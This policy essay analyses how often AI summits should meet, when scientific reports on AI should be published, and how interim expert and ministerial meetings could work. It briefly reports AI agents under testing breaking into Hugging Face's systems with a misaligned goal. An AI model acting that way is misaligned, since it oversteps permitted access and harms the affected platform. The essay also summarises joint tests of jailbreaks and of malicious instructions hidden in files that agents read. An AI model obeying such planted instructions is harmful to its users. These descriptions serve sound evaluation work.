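The one-month deadline for the interim meeting is the most optimistic assumption. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model on tasks it has already built. That would leave governments two or three weeks to read the result, consult their agencies and agree on a response. This might be enough time for a narrow question, such as whether to replace a test, but hardly for a new policy. If the deadline were two months and the meeting stayed on 1 July, the average delay would rise from 5.5 months to 6, and the longest would stay at 10.

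### The G20 and the Nuclear Security Summits

Leaders have held summits about every six months before, though only for about two years. The G20 had existed since 1999 as a forum of finance ministers and central bank governors. Its leaders first met in Washington in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They met again in London in April 2009, in Pittsburgh that September, in Toronto in June 2010 and in Seoul that November. In London, less than five months after the first summit, they agreed to triple the International Monetary Fund's lending resources to $750 billion.

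The G20 leaders decided to move to annual summits while they were still meeting more often. In Pittsburgh they made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation, scheduled two summits for 2010 and said they expected to meet annually after that. The worst of the financial panic had passed by then, and the forum was turning from emergency measures to slower work such as bank regulation. By the Toronto summit, governments also disagreed on whether to keep spending or start cutting their deficits, and another summit a few months later could not easily resolve that disagreement. The leaders next met in Cannes, a year after Seoul, and have mostly met annually since.

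G20 leaders could meet twice a year because their finance officials already knew each other and had the data they needed, and because the leaders had a single crisis to deal with. AI summits so far have no ministerial forum that well established to provide those relationships and data. Rapid progress in AI also has no obvious end after which leaders could meet less often, so twice-yearly summits would have to continue indefinitely, which the G20 never tried.

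The Nuclear Security Summits are the main precedent for a two-year interval. President Barack Obama hosted the first in Washington in April 2010 to help keep nuclear material out of terrorists' hands. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Their sherpas met several times between summits to negotiate texts and check on earlier promises. Governments also made individual pledges, with each summit serving as a deadline. For example, Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium by the Seoul summit, and the last of it left the country a few days before the summit opened.

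That interval suited the work. Removing uranium from a research reactor requires contracts, casks and guarded transport, which can easily take two years, and the uranium doesn't become more dangerous in the meantime. Some AI promises are similar, such as setting up a testing institute or passing a law. A promise to run a particular test is different because, if METR's trend held, models could handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long by the time leaders met to review it.

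The series ended for reasons other than its two-year interval. It was Obama's initiative, he was about to leave office, and the organisers had never meant it to be permanent. In 2016 the leaders ended the summits in that form and adopted action plans for five existing bodies, including the United Nations, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol. A contact group of officials continued the coordination. Russia, which has one of the world's largest stocks of nuclear material, had already stopped taking part and missed the last summit.

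Widely spaced summits were less risky when an agency with inspectors and a permanent staff worked between them and could take over when the series ended. The AI summits have no such agency. If leaders switched to holding them every two years now, they would need to give some other meeting the power to act between summits, or accept delays of up to 28 months.

### The costs of meeting often

Velasco and colleagues warn that frequent meetings can become repetitive, or make little progress on earlier promises, if governments lack preparation time and steady administrative support. The warning is sensible, but more time alone isn't enough, and the AI summits' record doesn't show that longer gaps produce better results. Seoul followed the shortest gap and secured the companies' promise on risk frameworks, while New Delhi followed the longest gap so far and produced a declaration with no concrete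 commitments. Politics explains much of this difference, since the American position had changed and India wanted a different kind of summit. Britain also co-hosted Seoul, so an experienced team could carry its work over from Bletchley.

Leaders' attention is limited, too, and other forums already compete for it. Tanner and colleagues list the meetings from six weeks in summer 2026. G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies in France in mid-June. In early July, Geneva hosted the UN's Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a long-running forum on the information society, all within five days. China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai a week later, followed by ministerial talks among Asia-Pacific economies. A second AI summit each year would have to compete with these, and leaders who had already discussed AI twice that summer might well send a deputy.

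The crowding is worst for governments with few officials. The UN panel cites the UN's trade and development agency, which counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that are not engaged in major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. For a small government, preparing for a meeting may be a bigger burden than travelling to it. Someone has to read the drafts, consult several ministries and form a view, and one person may have to do all of this. Virtual meetings save the air fare but still take up that person's time. Velasco and colleagues accept that frequent meetings can shut such countries out.

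Some of these governments may also care more about building their own capacity than about speed. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank this first in the consultations before the Global Dialogue, while most other groups put safety first. Quicker decisions on how to test the most advanced models would do little for a country that wants computing power and trained staff. Such a country would reasonably prefer one large summit a year, or even one every two years, with time to negotiate for what it needs.

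If only a core group attends the interim meeting, other governments don't have to prepare for it, but they are also left out of the discussion. This does little harm if the meeting only prepares material for a summit they will attend. Letting ministers take decisions at the interim meeting cuts the average delay from 10 months to 5.5, but it also makes the exclusion more harmful, because governments outside the core group could arrive at the annual summit to find the main questions about advanced AI already settled.

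Limiting what the interim meeting may decide would reduce this problem. Its decisions could apply only to the governments attending, and cover matters such as replacing an outdated test or directing their own institutes to examine a new model. Anything that asked other countries to contribute, or set a rule for them, would wait for the annual summit. Those decisions would still face the longer delay of 10 months on average and 16 at most, but governments with few officials most need the time for them.

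## Timing the scientific reports

The publication date of a scientific report affects how useful the report is to an AI summit, because reports take months to write and AI models keep changing in the meantime. Governments can therefore meet on time and still base their decisions on old evidence. The summits have mainly relied on the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them. The UN's scientific panel on AI now publishes assessments too.

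### From commission to briefing

Governments first commission a report. The writers collect research up to a cut-off date, draft the text and send it to reviewers, some of them nominated by governments. After publication, officials brief the sherpas, who decide what to use in the summit's text.

The second edition of the Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), took about a year to produce. Planning ran from February to July 2025. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers used evidence published before December 2025 and released the report on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The New Delhi summit opened 13 days later, when the newest evidence in the report was about eleven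 weeks old.

Only the stages after the cut-off make a report's evidence older. Planning happens before then, but it can leave the report's questions out of date if the writers settle the scope early and something unexpected happens afterwards. The evidence is also often older than the cut-off date suggests, because researchers need time to test a model and publish the results. The UN panel's July 2026 report, for example, cites an article from 1 June, but its figures on where the world's computing power is located are for 2025.

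How long government review takes depends on how much power the reviewers have. For the Safety Report, government nominees give technical feedback and the writers decide what to accept. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This approval probably makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but it takes longer and lets them soften the wording.

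A scientific report can become out of date within a few months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. People stopped the incident, so it doesn't refute the February statement. But an official who relied only on the February report in August would have missed the most relevant case so far.

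### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for the report in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before Paris. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the series throughout. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, including a writing team of over 30. Lucia Velasco, the first author of the Oxford memo, was one of the writers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

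The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries that nominated an adviser, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The list includes China but not the United States. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Montreal AI research institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

By late 2025 the writers had decided that one report a year was too slow. They published a first "Key Update", on capabilities and risks, on 15 October. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) says they did so because the field was "evolving too quickly for a single annual report". In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the chair and lead writers gave the example of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before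 answering. When the first edition came out, these models were new and their implications uncertain, but by October millions of people used them daily. A second update, published on 25 November, covered risk management and technical safeguards (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

The updates were shorter and more focused, but publication was still uneven over the year. Governments got nothing new from the series for more than eight months after January 2025, then two updates and a full report within 16 weeks. The updates were little help to anyone trying to follow AI during the summer of 2025, but they gave negotiators preparing for New Delhi some newer material by October.

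### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Its 40 members come from all the UN's regions and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its *Panel Members* list shows backgrounds in academia, companies, civil society and government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. At least two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 Safety Report, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it looks.

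The panel covers far more subjects than the Safety Report, including education, culture and the environment, but it does not cover military uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the panel's work. They dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and wrote its preliminary report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It wrote the report for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and published it on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. The panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its members affirm that they broadly agree with the report, though they do not each endorse every point. According to the *Preliminary Report*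 on the panel's website, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Between annual reports, the panel issues thematic briefs. In July it named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects. The first brief, published on 21 September, instead covered the Hugging Face incident. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the incident to between May and July, so the brief came out roughly seven to twelve weeks after it ended. The panel published an unedited version in time for the week when world leaders were in New York.

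### Doubts about the panel's independence

Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. The panel's founding resolution did little to reconcile these needs. According to the article, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text that didn't say how the panel would set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of member states sets these rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

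Money is the other concern. The panel's July report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, as contributors. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the report gives no amounts and that naming donors does not manage their influence. The article also asks whether governments filter the panel's findings and whether the panel sets its own agenda. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts". A conflict of interest would not show that anyone had changed a finding, but it would make published rules for handling conflicts more urgent.

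The panel has addressed concerns about government influence better than concerns about donors. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. According to the September press release, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". These assurances do not cover how the panel handles members' outside interests or what the donors gave.

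The first brief also drew criticism for its subject. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight as a new problem with AI agents, and gave too little weight to making companies pay for the harm. The criticism is partly fair. The panel's press release calls overlooked cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson" but treats the way companies train agents as the graver concern. However, the brief does discuss legal liability, including the difficulty of proving causation. Tucker and colleagues first ask why the panel chose this incident at all. That question would apply to any report written in response to events, because the choice of event determines what governments will discuss.

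### Counting back from Geneva

A summit could rely on an annual report alone, or add updates either at fixed dates or whenever an important finding appears. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each of the UN panel's working groups publish a report, an update six months later, and unscheduled reports on timely topics.

The Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027. If sherpas stop taking new subjects four months earlier, as in the earlier example of an annual summit, the agenda deadline is 21 February. The 2026 Safety Report was published 64 days after its cut-off. The table below assumes the same interval for any annual report, one month for a short update, and two weeks to brief the sherpas before their deadline. It also follows a hypothetical finding from 1 March 2027, such as a new kind of attack by AI agents.

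| Design | Newest evidence | Published | Age of newest evidence when the summit opens | When governments read about the 1 March finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report 13 days before the summit, as for New Delhi | 5 April 2027 | 8 June 2027 | 2.5 months | 8 June |
| Annual report in time for the sherpas | 5 December 2026 | 7 February 2027 | 6.5 months | After the summit |
| Report for the sherpas, with an update scheduled for June | 7 May 2027 | 7 June 2027 | 1.5 months on the update's subjects, 6.5 on the rest | 7 June, if the update covers it |
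| Report for the sherpas, with an update triggered by the finding | 1 March 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 3.7 months on the finding, 6.5 on the rest | 1 April |

The annual report with the fresher evidence is less useful because it arrives fifteen weeks after the sherpas' deadline. Leaders could quote it in speeches but would struggle to get anything from it into the declaration. The February report would reach sherpas with evidence only eleven weeks old, but by the time leaders met, AI agents might manage tasks two or three times as long if METR's trend held.

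Leaders would learn from a scheduled update in June whether anything important had changed. Governments could plan for it, and nobody could accuse the writers of choosing a convenient moment. The triggered update would reach governments two months earlier, when sherpas could still reopen a text for something serious, but its evidence would be older when the summit opened. If writing took ten weeks, about the middle of the range for the panel's first brief, the triggered update would come out on 10 May and its lead would shrink to four weeks.

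For Geneva, the best arrangement is probably a full report by early February and a short update in June, with the option of another if something serious happens in between. That option needs a published rule on who can call for an extra update and on what grounds, or every choice of subject will invite the criticism that Tucker and colleagues made. More updates also mean less time for review. Much of the Safety Report's standing comes from the comments of dozens of governments and institutions, and they can't all review a one-month update with the same care.

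The UN panel's next annual report will come too late for the sherpas. If it has the same lead times before the May Dialogue as the first report had before July, its newest evidence will be two to three months old in Geneva. That would be useful for leaders, but the report would come out at least two months after the sherpas' deadline. The 2026 Safety Report is available now, but its newest evidence will be almost 19 months old when the Geneva summit opens.

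### Whether the reports have changed summit texts

There is little sign so far that they have. The timing made it difficult in Paris, because the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before EU member states voted on the finished statement. According to one unconfirmed account, the organisers moved discussion of the report to a side event. If true, that would suggest the host gave it little prominence, but negotiators may or may not have read it.

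The official release said the 2026 report would "inform discussions" at the New Delhi summit, but the nearly final draft of the declaration went to EU delegations only a week after the report was published. The report focused on frontier risks, which governments left out of the declaration.

Late publication can't fully explain why the declaration contained no concrete commitments. India had a nominee on the advisory panel, which reviewed a draft before publication. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote a foreword to the report that singled out thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments as practical approaches. The host government therefore knew about these options before the public did. An earlier report would have given other governments more time to ask for concrete commitments, but this would have mattered only if they wanted them.

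The summits' influence on the report is easier to trace than the report's influence on the summits. After the companies' promise in Seoul, Bengio and colleagues could report that 12 companies had published or updated risk management frameworks in 2025. A better test of the report's influence would be to publish it before the agenda deadline and ask each government which findings it wants in the summit text. If a finding were then left out, late publication could not be the reason.

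## Running an interim expert meeting

Ministers can't approve a scientific finding, so even after a well-timed report, an interim expert meeting would have to turn the findings into options they can choose between. The summit series has no such meeting of its own, but a network of national testing bodies has done similar work since 2024, and governments have decades of experience with technical meetings under older treaties.

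### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, which governments released at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The founding members affirmed that statement in the network's *Mission statement* (2024). They held their first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit and less than three months before the Paris summit. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

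The San Francisco meeting was close to an interim expert meeting. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024), a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency, technical experts from the network's members met AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network. They discussed AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, and the members agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility.

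The members have also tested AI models together three times. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first attempt as a proof of concept for international testing.

| Joint test | Led by | Models | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
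| Multilingual test, February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English |
| Agent test, July 2025 | Singapore | Two unnamed models | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages | Agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average |

The two later exercises also had a cybersecurity part, led by the United Kingdom.

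Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the multilingual test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where a user words a request to get around a model's rules. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Literal translation was also inadequate. For example, an English name in a Japanese prompt makes the test less realistic.

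The agent test was harder to run. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. A third group was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates that varied by language, from 33% to 57% for one agent and from 14% to 35% for the other. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it, so these low rates don't measure only unsafe behavior.

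The results are more useful for learning how to grade a test than for judging which languages are safe. Two other AI models acted as judges, and they disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, usually because they were too lenient. Each agent attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each. If those tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between languages. Seah and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and emphasize their method over the scores.

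### Its change of name and its work in 2026

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from their title, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presents this as a sharper focus on the science of measurement, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name probably also made it easier for the United States to stay, since the American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name that June to become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and has said it will use the network to advocate for American interests as well as good measurement (CAISI, 2026).

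Since San Diego the network has mostly written guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members agreed on there and five questions they left open. The agreed points are sensible but general. For example, evaluators should know why they are running a test and report their uncertainty. The open questions are more interesting, and include how much to publish about a dangerous capability and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

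By the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, individual institutes had published essays on three of the five questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members had also finished their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for independent evaluators who use existing tests. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or the interpretation of results. Interpretation had been one of the members' priorities in San Francisco, and it is what a minister most needs from an expert. The members plan to cover agents next.

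Joint testing seems to have stalled. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for later exercises up to October 2026 and found none. The institutes may have shared results privately, but that would not benefit governments outside the network.

### What reached the summits, and why China's absence matters

The network has given the summits very little that governments could adopt. In San Francisco, members hoped to share principles on AI-generated content at the Paris summit and planned a broader joint test before it. That test dates from February 2025, the same month EU member states voted on the finished Paris statement, so its results could hardly have shaped the text. Members also planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. IAPS reports that AI companies at that summit promised to strengthen testing across languages, which the network had worked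 on for over a year. That work may have influenced the promise, but the companies had commercial reasons to want models that work in Indian languages.

Part of the difficulty is that the summits have moved to countries outside the network. Britain, South Korea and France are members, but India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are not, so the institutes have no colleague in those host governments whose job is to get a finding into the draft.

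DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that China was outside the network from the start. According to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues, China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, second to the United States with about 75%. If the network agrees on a test without China, Chinese developers have little reason to use it, and Chinese negotiators can reject the results at a summit as the work of a rival group. Velasco and colleagues warned that relying heavily on the network could discourage China from engaging with the summits at all.

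China has since backed alternatives. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Two groups could easily develop incompatible tests for the same danger.

Inviting China is difficult because institutes would share less about cyberattacks with a strategic rival in the room. It is also unclear whom to invite. China launched its counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the time of the Paris summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models itself. But it is a network of existing Chinese institutions, some of which could presumably send people who run tests.

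A practical compromise would be to invite Chinese experts to work on methods, using models that anyone can download and tasks that would not help an attacker. Governments could share sensitive results only in smaller groups. The United States and China also began a dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). They might discuss some of the sensitive material there, but that would leave everyone else out.

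### Three older processes

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, governments make decisions at a yearly meeting, usually in October or November. At that meeting they also give written questions to a panel of technical and economic experts. The panel publishes its answers before officials from the same governments meet as a working group in the middle of the following year. The officials question the experts and draft decisions, with square brackets around any words they still dispute. At the next yearly meeting, governments resolve the disputed wording, adopt the decisions and send the panel new questions. Separate panels on science and environmental effects produce full assessments about every four years.

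This procedure helped governments agree on HFCs, coolants that don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate. In 2015 they decided to negotiate limits and asked the panel about substitutes, including whether these would work in air conditioners in very hot countries. The working group met twice in 2016, and governments adopted the limits in Kigali that October. They gave later deadlines to some countries, including India and the Gulf states. Based on the panel's answer, they also allowed an exemption for certain equipment in the hottest climates.

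AI summits could copy this exchange of questions, answers and drafts without a treaty. Leaders would only need to include the questions in their text and set a date for the answers. Other reasons for the protocol's success don't apply to AI summits. It has binding limits, restrictions on trade with non-members and a fund that pays poorer countries' costs. Governments can also measure a banned chemical in tonnes, whereas AI institutes haven't yet agreed on what many test scores mean.

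The UN climate convention's technical bodies meet in Bonn each June, about five months before the annual conference. They work by consensus, and unfinished items normally move to the next session. Negotiators therefore have little reason to make concessions in June that ministers could trade for something in November. In 2023 delegations disagreed about what belonged on the agenda and adopted it only on the day before the two-week session ended.

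An AI expert meeting would have the same problem if officials used it to negotiate a first draft of the leaders' declaration. The problem might even be worse, because no rule brings an unfinished subject back to the next AI summit, so a new host can drop it. Experts should therefore send ministers a record of what they couldn't resolve and leave the declaration's wording to the sherpas.

The Biological Weapons Convention had a different weakness, the long delay between expert meetings and decisions. After talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, governments began a programme of yearly meetings. In most years, experts met in the summer and government representatives in December, on subjects such as laboratory security and disease surveillance. Both groups could discuss and promote "common understanding", but only a review conference, held about every five years, could make substantive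 decisions. By then the experts' proposals might be four years old, and the diplomats who had to act on them were often new. In 2016 governments at the review conference couldn't agree on a further programme, and no expert meeting took place the next year.

The meetings did help health officials, scientists and police officers get to know their counterparts and compare national practice, much as the AI institutes do now. To avoid this weakness, an AI expert meeting would need ministers who meet soon afterwards and have to respond, but it wouldn't need the power to bind governments.

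### The mandate, the questions and the papers

An interim expert meeting should start from a written mandate from the previous summit that states the questions, who will receive the answers and by what date. For example, if leaders want a common test of AI models' cyberattack abilities, they might ask experts to recommend one method, with its cost, and to send the recommendation to technology ministers a month before the ministers meet. The Seoul statement gave the AI safety institutes political backing but left much undecided, so in San Francisco they still had to discuss how to govern their network and how often to meet.

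A narrow mandate makes it easier for the chair to rule a political dispute out of order. But leaders write the mandate up to a year before the meeting, and AI may change in the meantime. They could leave one agenda item open and let the current and next hosts together choose a question that comes up later. If the summit can't agree on a mandate, those two hosts could issue one themselves, though a reluctant government could then say it never asked for the work.

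Three questions are probably enough for a two-day expert meeting. Velasco and colleagues' tentative core group has 16 members. If each speaks for ten minutes on every question, each question takes 2 hours and 40 minutes before any discussion. Two days provide about 12 working hours, which leaves four hours for discussion with three questions but only 1 hour and 20 minutes with four.

The French institute's advice to evaluators with limited resources is a good way to choose the meeting's questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it recommends first asking which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. "Are AI agents dangerous?" would not pass this test, but "Should institutes switch off a model's safeguards when they test it for cyberattacks?" would, because either answer changes what the institutes do.

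Delegations need the papers early enough to consult people at home. If the agenda closes a month before the meeting, the organisers have about a week to send the papers out and still give everyone three weeks to read them. Three weeks is little time for a small government, so each question should have a paper of a few pages, with the data in an annex.

Experts should also write down their own answers before they see anyone else's. In the network's agent test, Singapore kept the AI judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet so they wouldn't influence the human graders, a change participants had suggested after the multilingual test. In a meeting, a confident draft from the largest institute may similarly discourage others from reporting a different result. Writing separate answers is more work for everyone, but two pages per question would be enough.

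### The chair and the room

The summit host could supply the chair, who would then know the sherpas and what the host's leader wants. But the chair would leave after a year, just as the experts' work reached the leaders. A chair serving three years could follow a question from the mandate to the decision and remember why the experts rejected an option, though the longer term risks letting one person, or one country, steer the science.

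Two co-chairs would reduce both problems. One would be a scientist appointed for three years, and the other an official from the next host, replaced each time. Similarly, the co-chairs of the Montreal Protocol's expert panel can serve for several years, while those of its working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, change annually. The AI network has kept experienced people in charge, first an American chair and then a British coordinator, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom will host either of the next two summits.

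Closed sessions let participants speak frankly and keep dangerous details from attackers, but open sessions let outside researchers find mistakes and governments that weren't invited learn what to expect. Canada's institute has argued for publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. A meeting could similarly discuss results in private and publish the questions, the methods and a summary of the findings. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends a central record of discussions, decisions and follow-up tasks.

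Experts can compare papers online, which saves money and makes it easier for a small government's only specialist to take part. They will probably settle a real disagreement faster in person, with the test logs in front of them, and classified material may require a secure room. The network has met in person in San Francisco, Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, the last three times alongside a large machine-learning conference. Combining the events saves researchers a trip, but the conferences fall in July and December regardless of when leaders meet. For the Geneva summit in June 2027, a December meeting would come before the sherpas' assumed February deadline, but a July meeting would come after the summit.

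AI companies could attend as full participants or as witnesses. Velasco and colleagues want the leading companies in the core group, or as observers if only countries can be members. Companies know their models best and control access to the unreleased ones. However, a company that helps choose a test of its own models can influence its own result. The ozone panel includes people from industry, who serve as individuals and have to disclose their interests. That arrangement could work for general questions of method. When the meeting discusses a test of a company's own models, the company should answer the experts' questions, correct factual errors and leave before the experts draft their conclusions.

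### An output that ministers can use

Ministers need a few pages with the agreed findings, the remaining disagreements and two or three drafted options to choose between. The network's San Diego summary has the findings and disagreements but no options.

Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of attempts. An institute then has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in ten attempts, and a 64% chance in fifty. The experts might agree on this arithmetic but disagree about how many attempts to make. Most may prefer ten because fifty cost about five times as much, while a few object that ten will usually miss an ability that a patient attacker could use. The paper should give both views with their reasons. It could then offer ministers three options: ten attempts for every model, fifty for every model, or ten for most and fifty for the most capable. Each option would include its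 cost and a sentence that ministers could adopt as written.

Requiring full consensus involves the same trade-off as governments' line-by-line approval of the IPCC's climate summaries, and it lets a single delegation block a finding. Reporting majority and minority views preserves more information, but if government experts vote, they can quickly start siding with their countries' allies. The ozone panel aims for consensus and includes minority views in its reports. AI experts could do the same and give the reasons for each view without naming the countries behind it, so that an expert can disagree with an ally without causing a diplomatic dispute.

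### How expert meetings fail

Delegation lists give an early sign that a political dispute has reopened. If diplomats start to outnumber the people who run tests, governments are probably preparing to negotiate. Long arguments about the agenda, or about whether to use the word "safety", are another sign. The co-chairs can then record the dispute in a sentence, pass it to the ministers and move on.

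Governments may also be unwilling to receive experts' findings. In 2015 governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming. When they discussed it at the 2018 climate conference, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only "note" it. The conference welcomed its "timely completion" instead. Those governments at least had to take a position in front of the others. Nobody has to respond to the AI network's guidance, so a government can ignore it without anyone noticing. If the mandate names no recipient, or the recipient's next agenda doesn't mention the findings, nobody is likely to take them up.

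Secrecy has already made the joint tests less useful. Vij and colleagues named the two models in the multilingual test but not which results belonged to which, and Seah and colleagues did not name theirs. This was reasonable for exercises about method, and it may have kept companies cooperative. But a minister who read the published reports couldn't tell which developer to ask for a fix. For tests of dangerous abilities, experts could write a public version and a restricted annex that names the model. If institutes find that they have been repeating each other's unpublished tests, they are sharing too little with each other.

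A few countries may also end up supplying all the expertise. Adan and colleagues recorded each member's role in the three joint tests. Singapore and the United Kingdom led part of every test and ran models in all three, while no model runs by Kenya or Canada appear in the reports. For the agent test, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them. The records can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Two of the researchers, Sumaya Nur Adan and Robert Trager, also co-wrote the Oxford memo, so this criticism comes from people who favour technical cooperation.

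This concentration may affect the quality of the results. The AI judges in the agent test disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would be fairer but slower, and an inexperienced institute might make mistakes that a leading one would avoid. A smaller first step is to have a second institute rerun part of each test, as Australia and Japan did in the multilingual exercise. If Kenya reran a tenth of the agent tasks, its staff would learn to operate the test, and Singapore would find out whether its results hold on another institute's computers.

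## Running an interim ministerial meeting

Experts can recommend that national testing institutes repeat a cyberattack test fifty times on the most capable AI models, but they usually can't raise the money or order another department to help. Ministers have more of that authority. A technology or commerce minister often oversees the national testing institute, negotiates its budget and can ask regulators to use its results. Ministers can also make bargains that experts shouldn't. If one government objects to the cost of fifty runs, another government's minister can offer to run the tests for it, which can settle the dispute without involving the leaders.

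### One meeting or two

Velasco and colleagues leave open whether experts and ministers should meet together or separately, so the organiser has to decide.

A joint meeting is cheaper, and ministers can question the scientists directly. But the ministers would first see the experts' conclusions at the meeting, before anyone at home had worked out the cost or checked the law. Many would probably want to consult colleagues before deciding, so the decision would be delayed anyway. Experts may also hesitate to contradict their own minister in front of other governments.

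If the experts meet about four weeks before the ministers, officials can do this work in between. The agenda has to close a month earlier, but in the earlier example that added only two weeks to the average decision delay, which is worth accepting for a decision that ministers can carry out. The experts' co-chairs should also attend the ministers' meeting to explain the options and correct misunderstandings. A joint meeting still makes sense for a single narrow question that can't wait another month.

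### The Seoul summit as a test

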